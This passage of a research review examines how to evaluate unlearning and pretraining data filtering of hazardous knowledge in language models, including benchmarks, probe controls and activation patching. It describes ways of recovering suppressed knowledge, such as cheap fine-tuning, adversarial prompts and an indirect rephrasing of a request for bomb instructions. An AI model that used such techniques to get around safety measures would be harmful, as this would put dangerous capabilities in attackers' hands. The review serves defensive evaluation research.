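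Glarou and Jaggi also applied a common unlearning method to their filtered model, which raised the requirement only from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens. This experiment doesn't compare a filtered model with an unlearned one that had been exposed to the data, so it isn't evidence that filtering and unlearning are about equally fragile.

Even a quick return of performance can falsely suggest suppressed knowledge if the further training is related to the target. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the amino acids in protein sequences. They withheld all viral proteins and their close relatives from one such model, then trained it to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and laboratory measurements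 also rose, from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. Because the model had never trained on viruses, it had no suppressed knowledge of them to recover, and had presumably learned something about mutations in general. Evaluators who treat returning knowledge as a sign of suppression therefore have to choose training text as remote from the target as possible, or put a never-exposed model through the same training.

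A more troubling case is Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excluded the viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple probe on Evo 2's activations could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as a model trained without filtering. If this holds up, Evo 2 formed the features that such predictions need despite the filtering. As with any probe, though, some of its performance may come from the labelled examples used to train it.

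### Anthropic's 33%

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to show what counts as harmful, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless examples, then compared six ways of telling them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. But Claude was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they chose a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

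Chen and colleagues also tried filtering with the small classifier first and then with Claude. Although Claude had scored highest on the artificial examples, models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazard questions than models trained on everything. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A classifier's test score therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will fail to learn, and the only sure way to find out is to train the model.

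They pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They call this a 33% reduction relative to chance, which they compute from

share of capability kept = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

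With chance at 25%, the filtered model kept 5.8/8.7, or about 67%, of the above-chance accuracy, so filtering removed about 33%. If the margins are standard errors, that 33% is uncertain by about 6 points.

This is the formula for placing a score between floor and ceiling, with chance as the floor. If models with no relevant knowledge could score 28% on these questions through test-taking tricks, real knowledge would account for only 5.7 points of the unfiltered model's score, and the same 2.9-point drop would remove 51% of them.

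For the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues, the formula gives a reduction of 42% on multiple-choice questions and 105% on cloze questions, because the filtered model scored just below chance on cloze. The two studies' results are therefore closer than "33%" and "near chance" make them seem. Both found that filtering removed between a third and a half of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions. The claim of near-total ignorance comes from the cloze questions, which Chen and colleagues did not use.

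Filtering did not significantly reduce the harmless abilities that Chen and colleagues measured, including prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisy, improving at some filter settings and worsening at others. The 33% drop comes from one of several settings, so a fresh test might show a slightly different figure. Chen and colleagues left further training on harmful data to future work. Their study shows that filtered models know less, but it can't show whether the remaining score reflects knowledge that the filter missed.

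### How much there was to remove

A filter can only prevent learning that would otherwise have happened. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the full hazard test, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model of similar size, scored 72.4%. On the 1,076 cloze questions, the unfiltered model got about 391 right, compared with the 269 expected from guessing. The ignorance that filtering produced is therefore a loss of about 120 correct answers.

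The cloze questions may also miss some knowledge. Gemma-3 4B, another open model, scored 36.2% on them, almost the same as the unfiltered model, but scored nine points higher on multiple choice. So a cloze score near chance doesn't rule out some remaining knowledge of the subject. Unless shortcuts explain the nine-point difference, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores of 34% to 35% deserve more weight than they get in the headline result.

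The evidence for filtering is also limited to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which had filtered its data for toxic and harmful text. The model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was easier to push into harmful behavior with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything. If so, filtering could keep a model from learning a protocol but not from developing these tendencies.

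Later work suggests that filtering has more effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins more as model size increased, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. They note that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports it up to 5 billion. All of these models are smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, so the findings support its result but don't extend it to frontier scale. By August 2025, some frontier developers had said that they filter pretraining data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had described its methods or measured the effect.

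The growing gap is not entirely reassuring, because the filtered protein models also improved with size, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Between the smallest model and the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. A larger filtered model is therefore further behind the unfiltered model of the same size, but it is better at the withheld subject than a smaller filtered model.

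Filtering did most of its damage on retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had learned best. On several other families, the largest unfiltered model had so little advantage that filtering made almost no difference. The same may be true of hazardous biology in a model that scored just above 50%. Filtering the data for a stronger model would be a harder test, since there would be more knowledge to keep out.

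Whether cheap relearning counts against filtering depends on the model's purpose. A control only has to lack the knowledge when the evaluator tests it, whereas a model with published weights has to remain of little use after strangers train it further. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by training on the withheld virus families, for no more than about $79 for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. But that estimate is for a training run like O'Brien's, and those runs left the filtered models performing worse than the unfiltered one.

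O'Brien and colleagues agree that little computing is needed, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the obstacle, because the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together and a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. Data is less of an obstacle in some fields, such as viral proteins, where Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant sequences are already public.

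## The case for testing what a model can be made to do, whatever its training data

People deciding whether to release a model usually want to know whether it could help somebody do serious harm, and may not care how it gained the ability. On this view, safety depends on what the model can do, and resembling a model that never saw the data is neither necessary nor sufficient. An unlearned model that produces gibberish whenever virology comes up is unlike any retrained model, but it might be useless to an attacker under every attack anyone can devise. And a model that never saw a dangerous protocol might work it out or look it up. An evaluator who takes this view will concentrate on attacking the model itself and skip the control.

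### Two benchmarks without a control

O'Brien and colleagues took their hazard questions from a benchmark built on this view. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way of infecting machines, and a question can cover one of these without describing a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

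To test an unlearning method on WMDP, a researcher measures a model's accuracy before and after unlearning. The method should lower the WMDP score as much as possible while preserving scores on general benchmarks. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't claim that a model with a high score could help, because it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps that make a weapon.

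The first half of that reasoning holds only if the model scored low because it lacked the knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this on models treated with their own unlearning method, which pushes the activations for hazardous text in a chosen direction while keeping the model close to the original on harmless text. They report that linear probes and adversarial prompts could not recover the knowledge. But similar safeguards later failed under fine-tuning, which showed that a failed attack is evidence only about attacks of that strength.

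Researchers still score WMDP the same way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) ranks its unlearning method above an older one because two models answered fewer biology and cybersecurity questions correctly after the new method than after the older one, and scored slightly better on general tests.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built another benchmark, *RWKU*, without a control because they think nobody could make one. They chose knowledge of 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, as the target for removal. They consider retraining a large language model infeasible, and they add that a model may have learned a fact about a celebrity from many documents, which would be very hard to find in full. The developers of most open models don't release their pretraining data anyway. RWKU therefore supplies only the person's name and the original model. In place of the missing forget set,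 Jin and colleagues suggest having the model write about the person and then applying an unlearning method to that text.

The test for forgetting uses 13,131 questions. Of these, 3,268 ask the model to fill in a blank, 2,879 are direct questions, and 6,984 are attacks of nine kinds, including role play and questions asked in reverse. Another 11,379 questions check whether the model also lost knowledge of closely related subjects. Models that appeared to have forgotten a person when asked directly revealed more in response to fill-in-the-blank questions and attacks.

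This is a good argument for attacking models hard, since a plain question would have missed what the attacks brought out. It is harder to determine how much of that was stored knowledge. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that the open model Llama 3 8B answered correctly. This guarantees that a model that saw the data does well, but it doesn't show how well a model that never saw the data would do. The selection may even raise the second model's score, because a question that anybody could guess from its wording is more likely to be kept than one that requires knowing about the person.

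Jin and colleagues did include material the models had not seen. Several models reproduced Wikipedia passages about the 200 famous people more closely than passages from pages too recent to be in the training data, which showed that the models had learned about the people to begin with. But this comparison doesn't show how a model without that knowledge would score on the 13,131 questions. Measuring that would require putting the same questions to a model that had never learned about Stephen King.

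### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, make the most general argument against treating the retrained model as a safety standard. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, they argue that people use "unlearning" for two aims, removing the influence of particular training data and preventing certain outputs. They argue that these aims need different methods and that achieving one does not achieve the other.

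The simplest example is a phone number. A developer can delete every document that contains it and retrain from scratch, and the new model may still generate the number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. In a more worrying example, the developer retrains without one patient's records but keeps the records of similar patients. A user then puts the first patient's address and demographic details into the prompt. The model combines them with what it learned from the other patients' records, and its answer reveals the first patient's state of health, which removing the records was meant to prevent.

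Bogen and colleagues also describe an image generator, CommonCanvas, whose training data showed Mickey Mouse only in personal photographs. They count it as a "gold-standard" model because it never trained on Disney's copyrighted pictures of him, yet it can still generate him. Retraining can exclude only items that somebody can find in a dataset, so it can't target what they call latent information, meaning patterns that a model learns across many documents, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

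Output tests are still not sufficient. Bogen and colleagues also distinguish a model's outputs from the uses people make of them. An answer that looks harmless in an evaluation can be a step in someone's harmful plan, and no evaluator can anticipate every plan. They add that methods for preventing outputs only make those outputs less likely. An evaluator therefore has to decide which aim is at stake. If a law requires a company to delete a record from its training data, a model that never mentions the record probably doesn't comply, even if it withstands attacks. If the aim is to stop a model from giving out a protocol, deleting papers from the training data may not be enough.

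### With the passage and without it

O'Brien and colleagues tested the same gap on their filtered models. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the collection that accompanies WMDP and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models then answered each question both alone ("closed-book") and with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

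Filtering made little difference when models were given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered and unfiltered models both did well on this open-book form. Filtered models could still read about the subject, but without the abstract they had to rely on what they had learned in training, which did not include the withheld facts.

Circuit-breaking scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. When the researchers added it to the filtered models, the models could no longer answer reliably even with the answer in the prompt. So two models with the same filtered pretraining, and therefore the same initial knowledge, differed greatly in what a user could get out of them. This strongly supports the claim that a model's lack of knowledge does not determine what it can be made to do. After fine-tuning on hazardous text, however, every model the researchers tested answered well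 with the abstract in the prompt, including those with both filtering and circuit-breaking.

So a low closed-book score is poor evidence that a model with web search can't supply an answer. But the experiment doesn't measure how much such a model could do. It gave the model the one abstract that contained the answer, whereas a model with a search tool has to find the right paper, recognise it and often combine it with others. The questions were also designed to be easy once the abstract was available. Picking out a stated fact is much easier than guiding somebody through laboratory work, and a model without the relevant knowledge might fail at that even if it could search the literature.

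Filtering can still help if the developer controls what the model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company serving a filtered model over the internet could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Nobody can enforce that restriction on people who have downloaded the weights.

In a 2025 footnote, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger from search tools because an attacker who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, he attributes the footnote to thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He says that he knows how to write code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture"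 of filtering and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution, although attackers can fine-tune an open model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

O'Brien now wants an open-weight model that can neither learn the target knowledge nor reason about it when somebody supplies it. Matching a never-exposed model would not be enough, because such a model can still reason well about a text it is given. His coding example supports the claim that a tool can greatly speed up somebody who already has the information. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because nobody had filtered programming out of those agents' training data. A closer test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same long task and search tool, then measure how far the filtered one falls behind.

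Another objection in the forum discussion doesn't depend on tools. A commenter on O'Brien's original announcement of the paper asked whether he had tried requesting instructions indirectly. A model trained on no text about bombs might refuse or fail when asked how to build one, but respond usefully if asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in all directions in under a second. The commenter conceded that language models had been bad at this kind of invention so far, but general texts on physics, engineering, news and fiction might contain enough scattered pieces to make reconstructing the instructions fairly easy. The only sure way to prevent this would then be to remove the general knowledge or the reasoning ability that makes the model useful.

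If that is right, a filtered model's failure on direct questions is weak evidence of safety, and an evaluator also has to ask indirect ones. The commenter offered no experimental evidence, and neither WMDP nor the open-book test contains indirect questions.

### What a score means without a reference

Defenders of the retrained standard agree that capability matters. Yoon and colleagues describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression and RWKU as a measure of how robustly a model's knowledge has been suppressed, and accept both as legitimate aims. They object to what people infer from the scores. If a benchmark rewards a model for failing to give the reference answer, methods that block answers have a built-in advantage, and researchers who compete on the benchmark will get better at blocking. The scores can then improve for years without any model becoming more like one that never learned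 the material.

On the multiple-choice version of the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues screened for shortcuts, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored 34% to 35% before any attack. Suppose that an unlearned model scores 26% on the same questions, and that fine-tuning on biology papers raises its score to 38%. Compared with the filtered models, 26% is suspiciously low, and about nine of the 12 points gained only bring the model up to the level of models that never saw the material. Without this control, the low score would look like ignorance and the whole gain like recovered knowledge. To tell whether even the last three points were knowledge the model had retained, we would need to give a filtered model the same fine-tuning. Its score could easily rise by as much, since the papers teach the subject.

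Defenders of capability testing can argue that it doesn't matter whether an attack uncovered the knowledge or taught it, because a real attacker could do the same. This is a serious argument for open-weight models, since a model that becomes dangerous after 100 steps of training is a risk even if it lacked the knowledge before. But the two attacks require different materials. An attacker can uncover suppressed knowledge with harmless text, as the Wikipedia experiment showed. Teaching the model requires the dangerous papers, and someone who has those already has much of what the model would provide. To measure how much the model adds, capability testing therefore also needs a control, in which the same attacker works without the model, using a search engine and the papers.

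The reply fails for lucky answers. A model that picks the right option because it is the longest would not help a real attacker, who does not have four expert-written options to choose from. A test that counts such answers as capability overstates the danger, and then overstates the gain in safety when they disappear.

Training history also matters more when a model's weights are public. Li and colleagues proposed that companies use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from closed models just before deploying them. Attackers are then limited to prompts and whatever fine-tuning the company permits, so suppressing the knowledge is enough if the suppression survives those attacks. Once the weights are public, an evaluator can't test everything that strangers might do to the model over the following years. Evidence that the model never had the knowledge becomes more valuable because it doesn't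 depend on anticipating every attack.

### Where the views part

Much of the dispute disappears once each side says whether it is asking about deletion or capability, but four disagreements about facts remain.

One question is whether tests for hidden knowledge have a known false-alarm rate, meaning how often a given attack produces correct answers from models that never had the knowledge. If evaluators knew this rate, they could subtract it and would not need a new control for every model. Neither WMDP nor RWKU came with such a rate. If the rate varies a lot between models, evaluators can't rely on an old measurement, and the retraining side is right to insist on a matched control.

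They also disagree about whether a model can reconstruct knowledge that its developers withheld from training. If it can, a never-exposed model may be dangerous, and an unlearned model that matches it perfectly is no safer. If models can do this only rarely or poorly, then for an unlearned model without search tools, resembling a never-exposed model is good evidence that the knowledge was deleted and that the model is safe.

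Retraining a model without the data behind a capability also assumes that somebody can identify that data. Jin and colleagues doubt this even for facts about one celebrity, and Bogen and colleagues doubt it for anything a model learns as a pattern across documents. Yoon and colleagues would treat a request without a definite forget set as a matter of policy, which preserves their definition but means it doesn't cover many of the capabilities that worry people most. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a partial counterexample, since it started from a list of papers and still removed a good deal of the knowledge that the questions test.

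Both sides also need to know whether results from small controls hold for large models. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* have about seven billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found its filter more effective as models grew, which suggests that small controls understate what filtering can do. But O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to fail in the long run as models become more capable. He has also said that he finds it hard to reconcile his own positive results, and those of Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, with negative results from OpenAI. If small controls are a poor guide, evaluators will have to attack the largest models without knowing what the same attack would achieve on a comparable model that never saw the data, unless a developer pays for a control of the same size.

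## How internal tests are calibrated on models known to lack the knowledge

Evaluators can measure how often an internal test gives a false positive by running it on models that never had the knowledge. This check matters more for probes than for most tests, because a probe can learn a good deal from its labels alone.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 statements about a dangerous laboratory protocol, each labelled true or false, trains a probe on a model's activations for half of them, and tests it on the other half. Whoever wrote the statements made many of the false ones by replacing the real organism with a more familiar one. A language model's activations reflect how common words are, so the probe can learn to associate familiar organisms with false statements. It will then score above 50% on the second half even though the model has no knowledge of the protocol. Splitting the data prevents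 the probe from scoring well by memorising particular statements, but not by using a pattern present in both halves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a model's activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from those activations, whether or not the model has learned the task.

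### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word in a sentence was. The probes got about 97% right, but they might simply have memorized each word's part of speech from their training labels, for example that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

To find out how easily a probe could memorise tags, the researchers set it a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes to predict these tags instead of the real ones. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones is called its selectivity.

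A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network can learn random tags almost as well as real ones. Cutting its hidden units to 10 lowered its random-tag score to 80.6% and left its real-tag score at 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

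Selectivity has had critics for years, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals for AI safety, still presents it as a way to check a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the control task quite unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when an untrained language model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so comparing selectivity between two models is risky. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit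 the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This number stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

The other old remedy keeps the real labels and runs the probe on a network whose weights are still random. If the probe does nearly as well there, training the network contributed little to the score. Untrained networks are surprisingly informative, mainly because their activations still record which words went in. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), trained networks beat untrained ones at identifying parts of speech but did worse at identifying words. *No Training Required* (2019) found random sentence encoders very competitive with trained ones on tasks that mostly required noticing certain words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports that probes on two untrained models clearly beat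 always guessing the most frequent answer, though they did far worse than probes on the trained versions. It warns that an untrained baseline can mislead, since the probe may be picking up little more than which words are present.

### What a never-exposed model adds

Random labels work badly as a control for statements of fact. Hewitt and Liang's design relies on the same words appearing in both the probe's training text and its test text, but statements about a protocol don't recur like that. If none of the test statements appears in the training half, no probe can beat 50% on random labels except by luck, so selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus 50 points. The control also can't reveal whether a probe is using the familiarity of organisms to identify false statements, because randomising the labels breaks the link between familiarity and falsehood.

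If a probe can tell true statements from false ones by their wording alone, testing it on an untrained network can expose this. But a trained language model also represents which substances usually appear together and which sentences sound like real biology. A probe can use this to guess which statements are true even if the model knows nothing about the protocol. An untrained network lacks this general knowledge, so its score can be too low to serve as the baseline for a model that lacks only the protocol. Its score can also be too high if the answer depends on exact words that an untrained network happens to preserve better.

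A never-exposed model has the general knowledge and lacks only the target knowledge, and the researcher can train the probe on the real labels. Suppose a probe for knowledge of a protocol scores 52% on an untrained network, 61% on never-exposed models and 85% on the exposed model. Then wording accounts for roughly two points above chance, general knowledge for about nine more, and exposure to the protocol for the remaining 24. The parts may not add up so neatly in practice, but without the score from the never-exposed models, the evaluator would attribute 33 points to knowledge of the protocol.

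### Thirty models with the knowledge and thirty without

Calibrating a test requires a range of scores, but a single model that never saw the data gives only one. In 2025, *OpenUnlearning* produced such a range for tests based on TOFU's invented authors by fine-tuning 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Only half of the copies had the 20 target authors in their training data.

The researchers tried to vary the models in each pool in ways unrelated to the target knowledge. Some exposed models trained on the original questions and answers about the 20 authors, some on reworded answers, and some on long biographies. Some never-exposed models trained only on the other 180 authors, while others also trained on biographies of real celebrities or on the questions about the 20 authors paired with wrong answers. The models trained on wrong answers are particularly useful controls because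 they were trained on the same questions in the same style, so a test that only detects familiarity with the questions will wrongly indicate that they have the knowledge. For each kind of data, the researchers used five learning rates and saved the model after five and ten passes through the data, which makes 30 models in each pool.

They then scored each of 12 tests by the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of exposed models that a test correctly flags against the share of never-exposed models that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed model scores higher than a randomly chosen never-exposed one. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 such pairs. A test that scores the exposed model higher in every pair has an area of 1, and one that does so in only half of them is no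 better than chance.

The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95, or about 855 of the 900 pairs. *OpenUnlearning* changed the ratio's formula to the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of right and wrong answers, so a higher score means more knowledge. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given before it completes the rest word for word, reached 0.92. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, it scores 0.7.

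ROUGE, the word-overlap score, reached only 0.79, so a never-exposed model scored higher than an exposed one in about a fifth of the pairs. The probability of a paraphrased right answer performed worst, at 0.71. The truth ratio did better by comparing that same probability with the probability of wrong answers. The comparison probably helps because longer training and higher learning rates make all answers in the TOFU style more probable, whether right or wrong.

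All 12 tests use only a model's outputs. The researchers also tried a form of probing, in which they took the activations from layer 11 of 16 and turned them into words with the output layer of a model trained without the target authors. They reported that the probed models scored poorly on every metric and showed "little discernible trends". This probe isn't trained on true-or-false labels, so its failure is weak evidence about probes that are. The probe may have failed because an output layer trained on activations from layer 16 is bad at decoding those from layer 11. The researchers also used the probing results to check how stable the 12 metrics were, but 11 of the 12 scored 0.99 or 1, and they left probing out of the final comparison because it was so uninformative.

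### Patching activations from one model into another

In May 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* calibrated an internal test on models known to lack the knowledge. The test uses the model exposed to the data to read the other models' activations, so it doesn't require training a probe.

For example, a question asks what genre an author writes in, and the answer is "historical fiction". The researchers run the question and answer through the exposed model and record the probability it gives to each token of the answer. They then run the same text through a retrained model, copy its activations at one layer, and paste them into the exposed model at the positions where it predicts the answer. The exposed model's later layers continue the computation from the pasted activations. If the answer becomes much less probable, the exposed model had information at that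 layer that the retrained model lacks.

The researchers repeat this with activations from the unlearned model and compare the two drops:

share erased at a layer = (drop with the unlearned model's activations) / (drop with the retrained model's activations)

They measure each drop in log-probability per token, ignore layers where the retrained model causes almost no drop, and set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. They then average the ratios over the layers to get a score for each question, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model causes a larger drop. The average over all questions is the model's Unlearning Depth Score. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model.

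For one unlearned model and the answer "historical fiction", the log-probability per token dropped by 1.299 at layer 13 with the retrained model's activations and by 0.299 with the unlearned model's. These drops cut the probability per token to about 27% and 74% of its original value, respectively. The second drop is 23% of the first, so only 23% of the knowledge at that layer was gone. The score for the whole question was 0.209.

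The logit lens, a popular shortcut, gave the same model 0.801 on this question, which would suggest that most of the knowledge had gone. It uses the exposed model's output layer to convert activations directly into word probabilities. If unlearning has changed the information into a form that this layer can't decode, the logit lens will miss it. Patching runs the activations through the remaining layers first, which could still recover the answer.

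This method needs the retrained model as a baseline. The researchers replace activations only where the exposed model predicts the answer, so that model can still use its own knowledge from earlier in the sentence, such as what it associates with the author's name, which makes both drops smaller. Without the baseline, a small drop could mean either that the unlearned model had kept the knowledge or that the exposed model had supplied it.

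On model pools designed like *OpenUnlearning*'s, patching had the highest area under the curve of 20 measures, at 0.971, followed by the truth ratio at 0.947 and the logit lens at 0.927. Centred kernel alignment, the measure of internal similarity that Kim and colleagues applied to image classifiers, reached only 0.648. A model can therefore look internally different from the retrained one without having kept the knowledge, or look similar despite having kept it.

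Patching's lead over the truth ratio is small, about 22 of 900 pairs. With 30 models on each side, areas this high have standard errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. These figures can also vary between papers, as ROUGE scored 0.79 in *OpenUnlearning* and 0.722 here. The better argument for patching is that it detected knowledge that another internal test had missed, as in the "historical fiction" example.

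The score also has serious limits as evidence that knowledge is absent. The researchers suggest treating a model as erased if it scores above 0.77, the boundary that best separated the two pools. But they also tested models trained on only some of the 20 target authors. A model that had missed half of them scored 0.496, and one that had missed a tenth scored 0.153, so the score roughly tracks the share of the material that a model never saw. A model that still knew everything about four of the 20 authors could therefore score around 0.8 and pass. That might be tolerable for invented novelists, but if a model retained a fifth of a weapons protocol, that fifth could be the part that matters.

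An average can also hide large differences between types of question. In one model trained to unlearn by replying "I don't know", the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other type, including names and book titles.

Because the ratio is cut off at 1, the score can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that unlearning has damaged. A method that trains the model to give the correct token a lower probability scored 0.871, well above the threshold. But its outputs were very unlike the retrained model's under membership-inference attacks, with an average likeness of 0.091, where 1 is a match. The likeness score ignores direction, so it can't show whether the unlearning went too far or not far enough.

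The researchers tested the method only on TOFU and only on short factual answers, and they acknowledge that it needs a retrained model. They found that the second set of drops, which can be measured without one, ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the full method (a rank correlation of 0.994), but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best model has lost the knowledge.

Patching may work for checking an unlearned model against a control fine-tuned from the same base, but not for comparing an exposed model with a filtered twin. The study used Llama models of three sizes, but it only patched activations between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, whose layers presumably represent things in similar ways. Two models pretrained separately would probably arrange their activations differently, so pasting one's activations into the other could ruin its predictions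 regardless of what either had learned.

### A different ranking for models that read images

Good calibration on one kind of model may not carry over to another. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-pool method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both pictures and text. The table gives the areas for some measures in the three studies.

| Measure | *OpenUnlearning* | *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* | Chen, He and colleagues |
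|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Membership inference from the model's loss | 0.93 | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.891 | not tested |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| Probability of a paraphrased right answer | 0.71 | 0.707 | not tested |
| Activation patching | not tested | 0.971 | not tested |
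| Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with a retrained model | not tested | not tested | 0.991 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | not tested | not tested | 0.626 |

The truth ratio, the best of *OpenUnlearning*'s 12 tests, came eighth of 13 on the image model, behind both ROUGE and the plain probability of the right answer. The model, the data and some details of the metrics all differed, so the table can't show which caused the drop. An evaluator who had chosen the truth ratio for its 0.95 in *OpenUnlearning* would have had a much weaker test than expected on the image model.

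In each of the two later studies, the measure with the highest area uses a retrained model as its reference. But a reference doesn't always improve a test. In the patching study, scaling loss-based membership inference against a retrained model slightly reduced how well it separated the pools, from 0.902 to 0.891.

Chen, He and colleagues also describe how to run a label-trained probe properly. They use a linear probe, test it on people who do not appear in its training data, and compare the result with both the older control, random labels, and the newer one, a matching model that never saw the target. They probed unlearned models at two layers, but the probe is not among the 13 measures they scored on the two pools. So none of the three studies gives a false-alarm rate for the kind of probe that worried Hewitt and Liang.

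### No false alarms among 30

Suppose an evaluator runs such a probe on 30 never-exposed models and it flags none of them. The probe's false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the models are independent, the chance of 30 clean results is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out only rates above roughly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of controls gives a quick approximation of this limit.

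| Controls, none flagged | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single false alarm among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

*OpenUnlearning*'s 30 controls are not independent. They came from only 15 training runs, each saved once halfway through and once at the end, and those runs used only three kinds of training data. If false alarms depend mostly on the data, for example because training on wrong answers triggers them, the effective number of controls is closer to three. Every model also came from the same pretrained Llama, so the controls can't show how the test would behave on a different base model. To get a false-alarm rate that holds more widely, evaluators should vary the base model and the data before adding more learning rates.

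The area under the curve doesn't determine what share of exposed models a test catches when its threshold is set above every control's score. With 30 exposed models and 30 never-exposed controls, an area of 0.95 means that the control scored higher in 45 of the 900 pairs. If those 45 come from three controls that each outscored 15 exposed models, the test misses those 15 and catches 50% of the exposed models. If they come from three exposed models that each scored below 15 controls, the test misses only those three and catches 90%.

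### Where to put the threshold

Both *OpenUnlearning* and Chen, He and colleagues choose the threshold that classifies the most models correctly. This treats a false alarm and a missed exposed model as equally bad. Someone who wants to claim that knowledge is absent should care much more about misses. Invented results for a probe show why:

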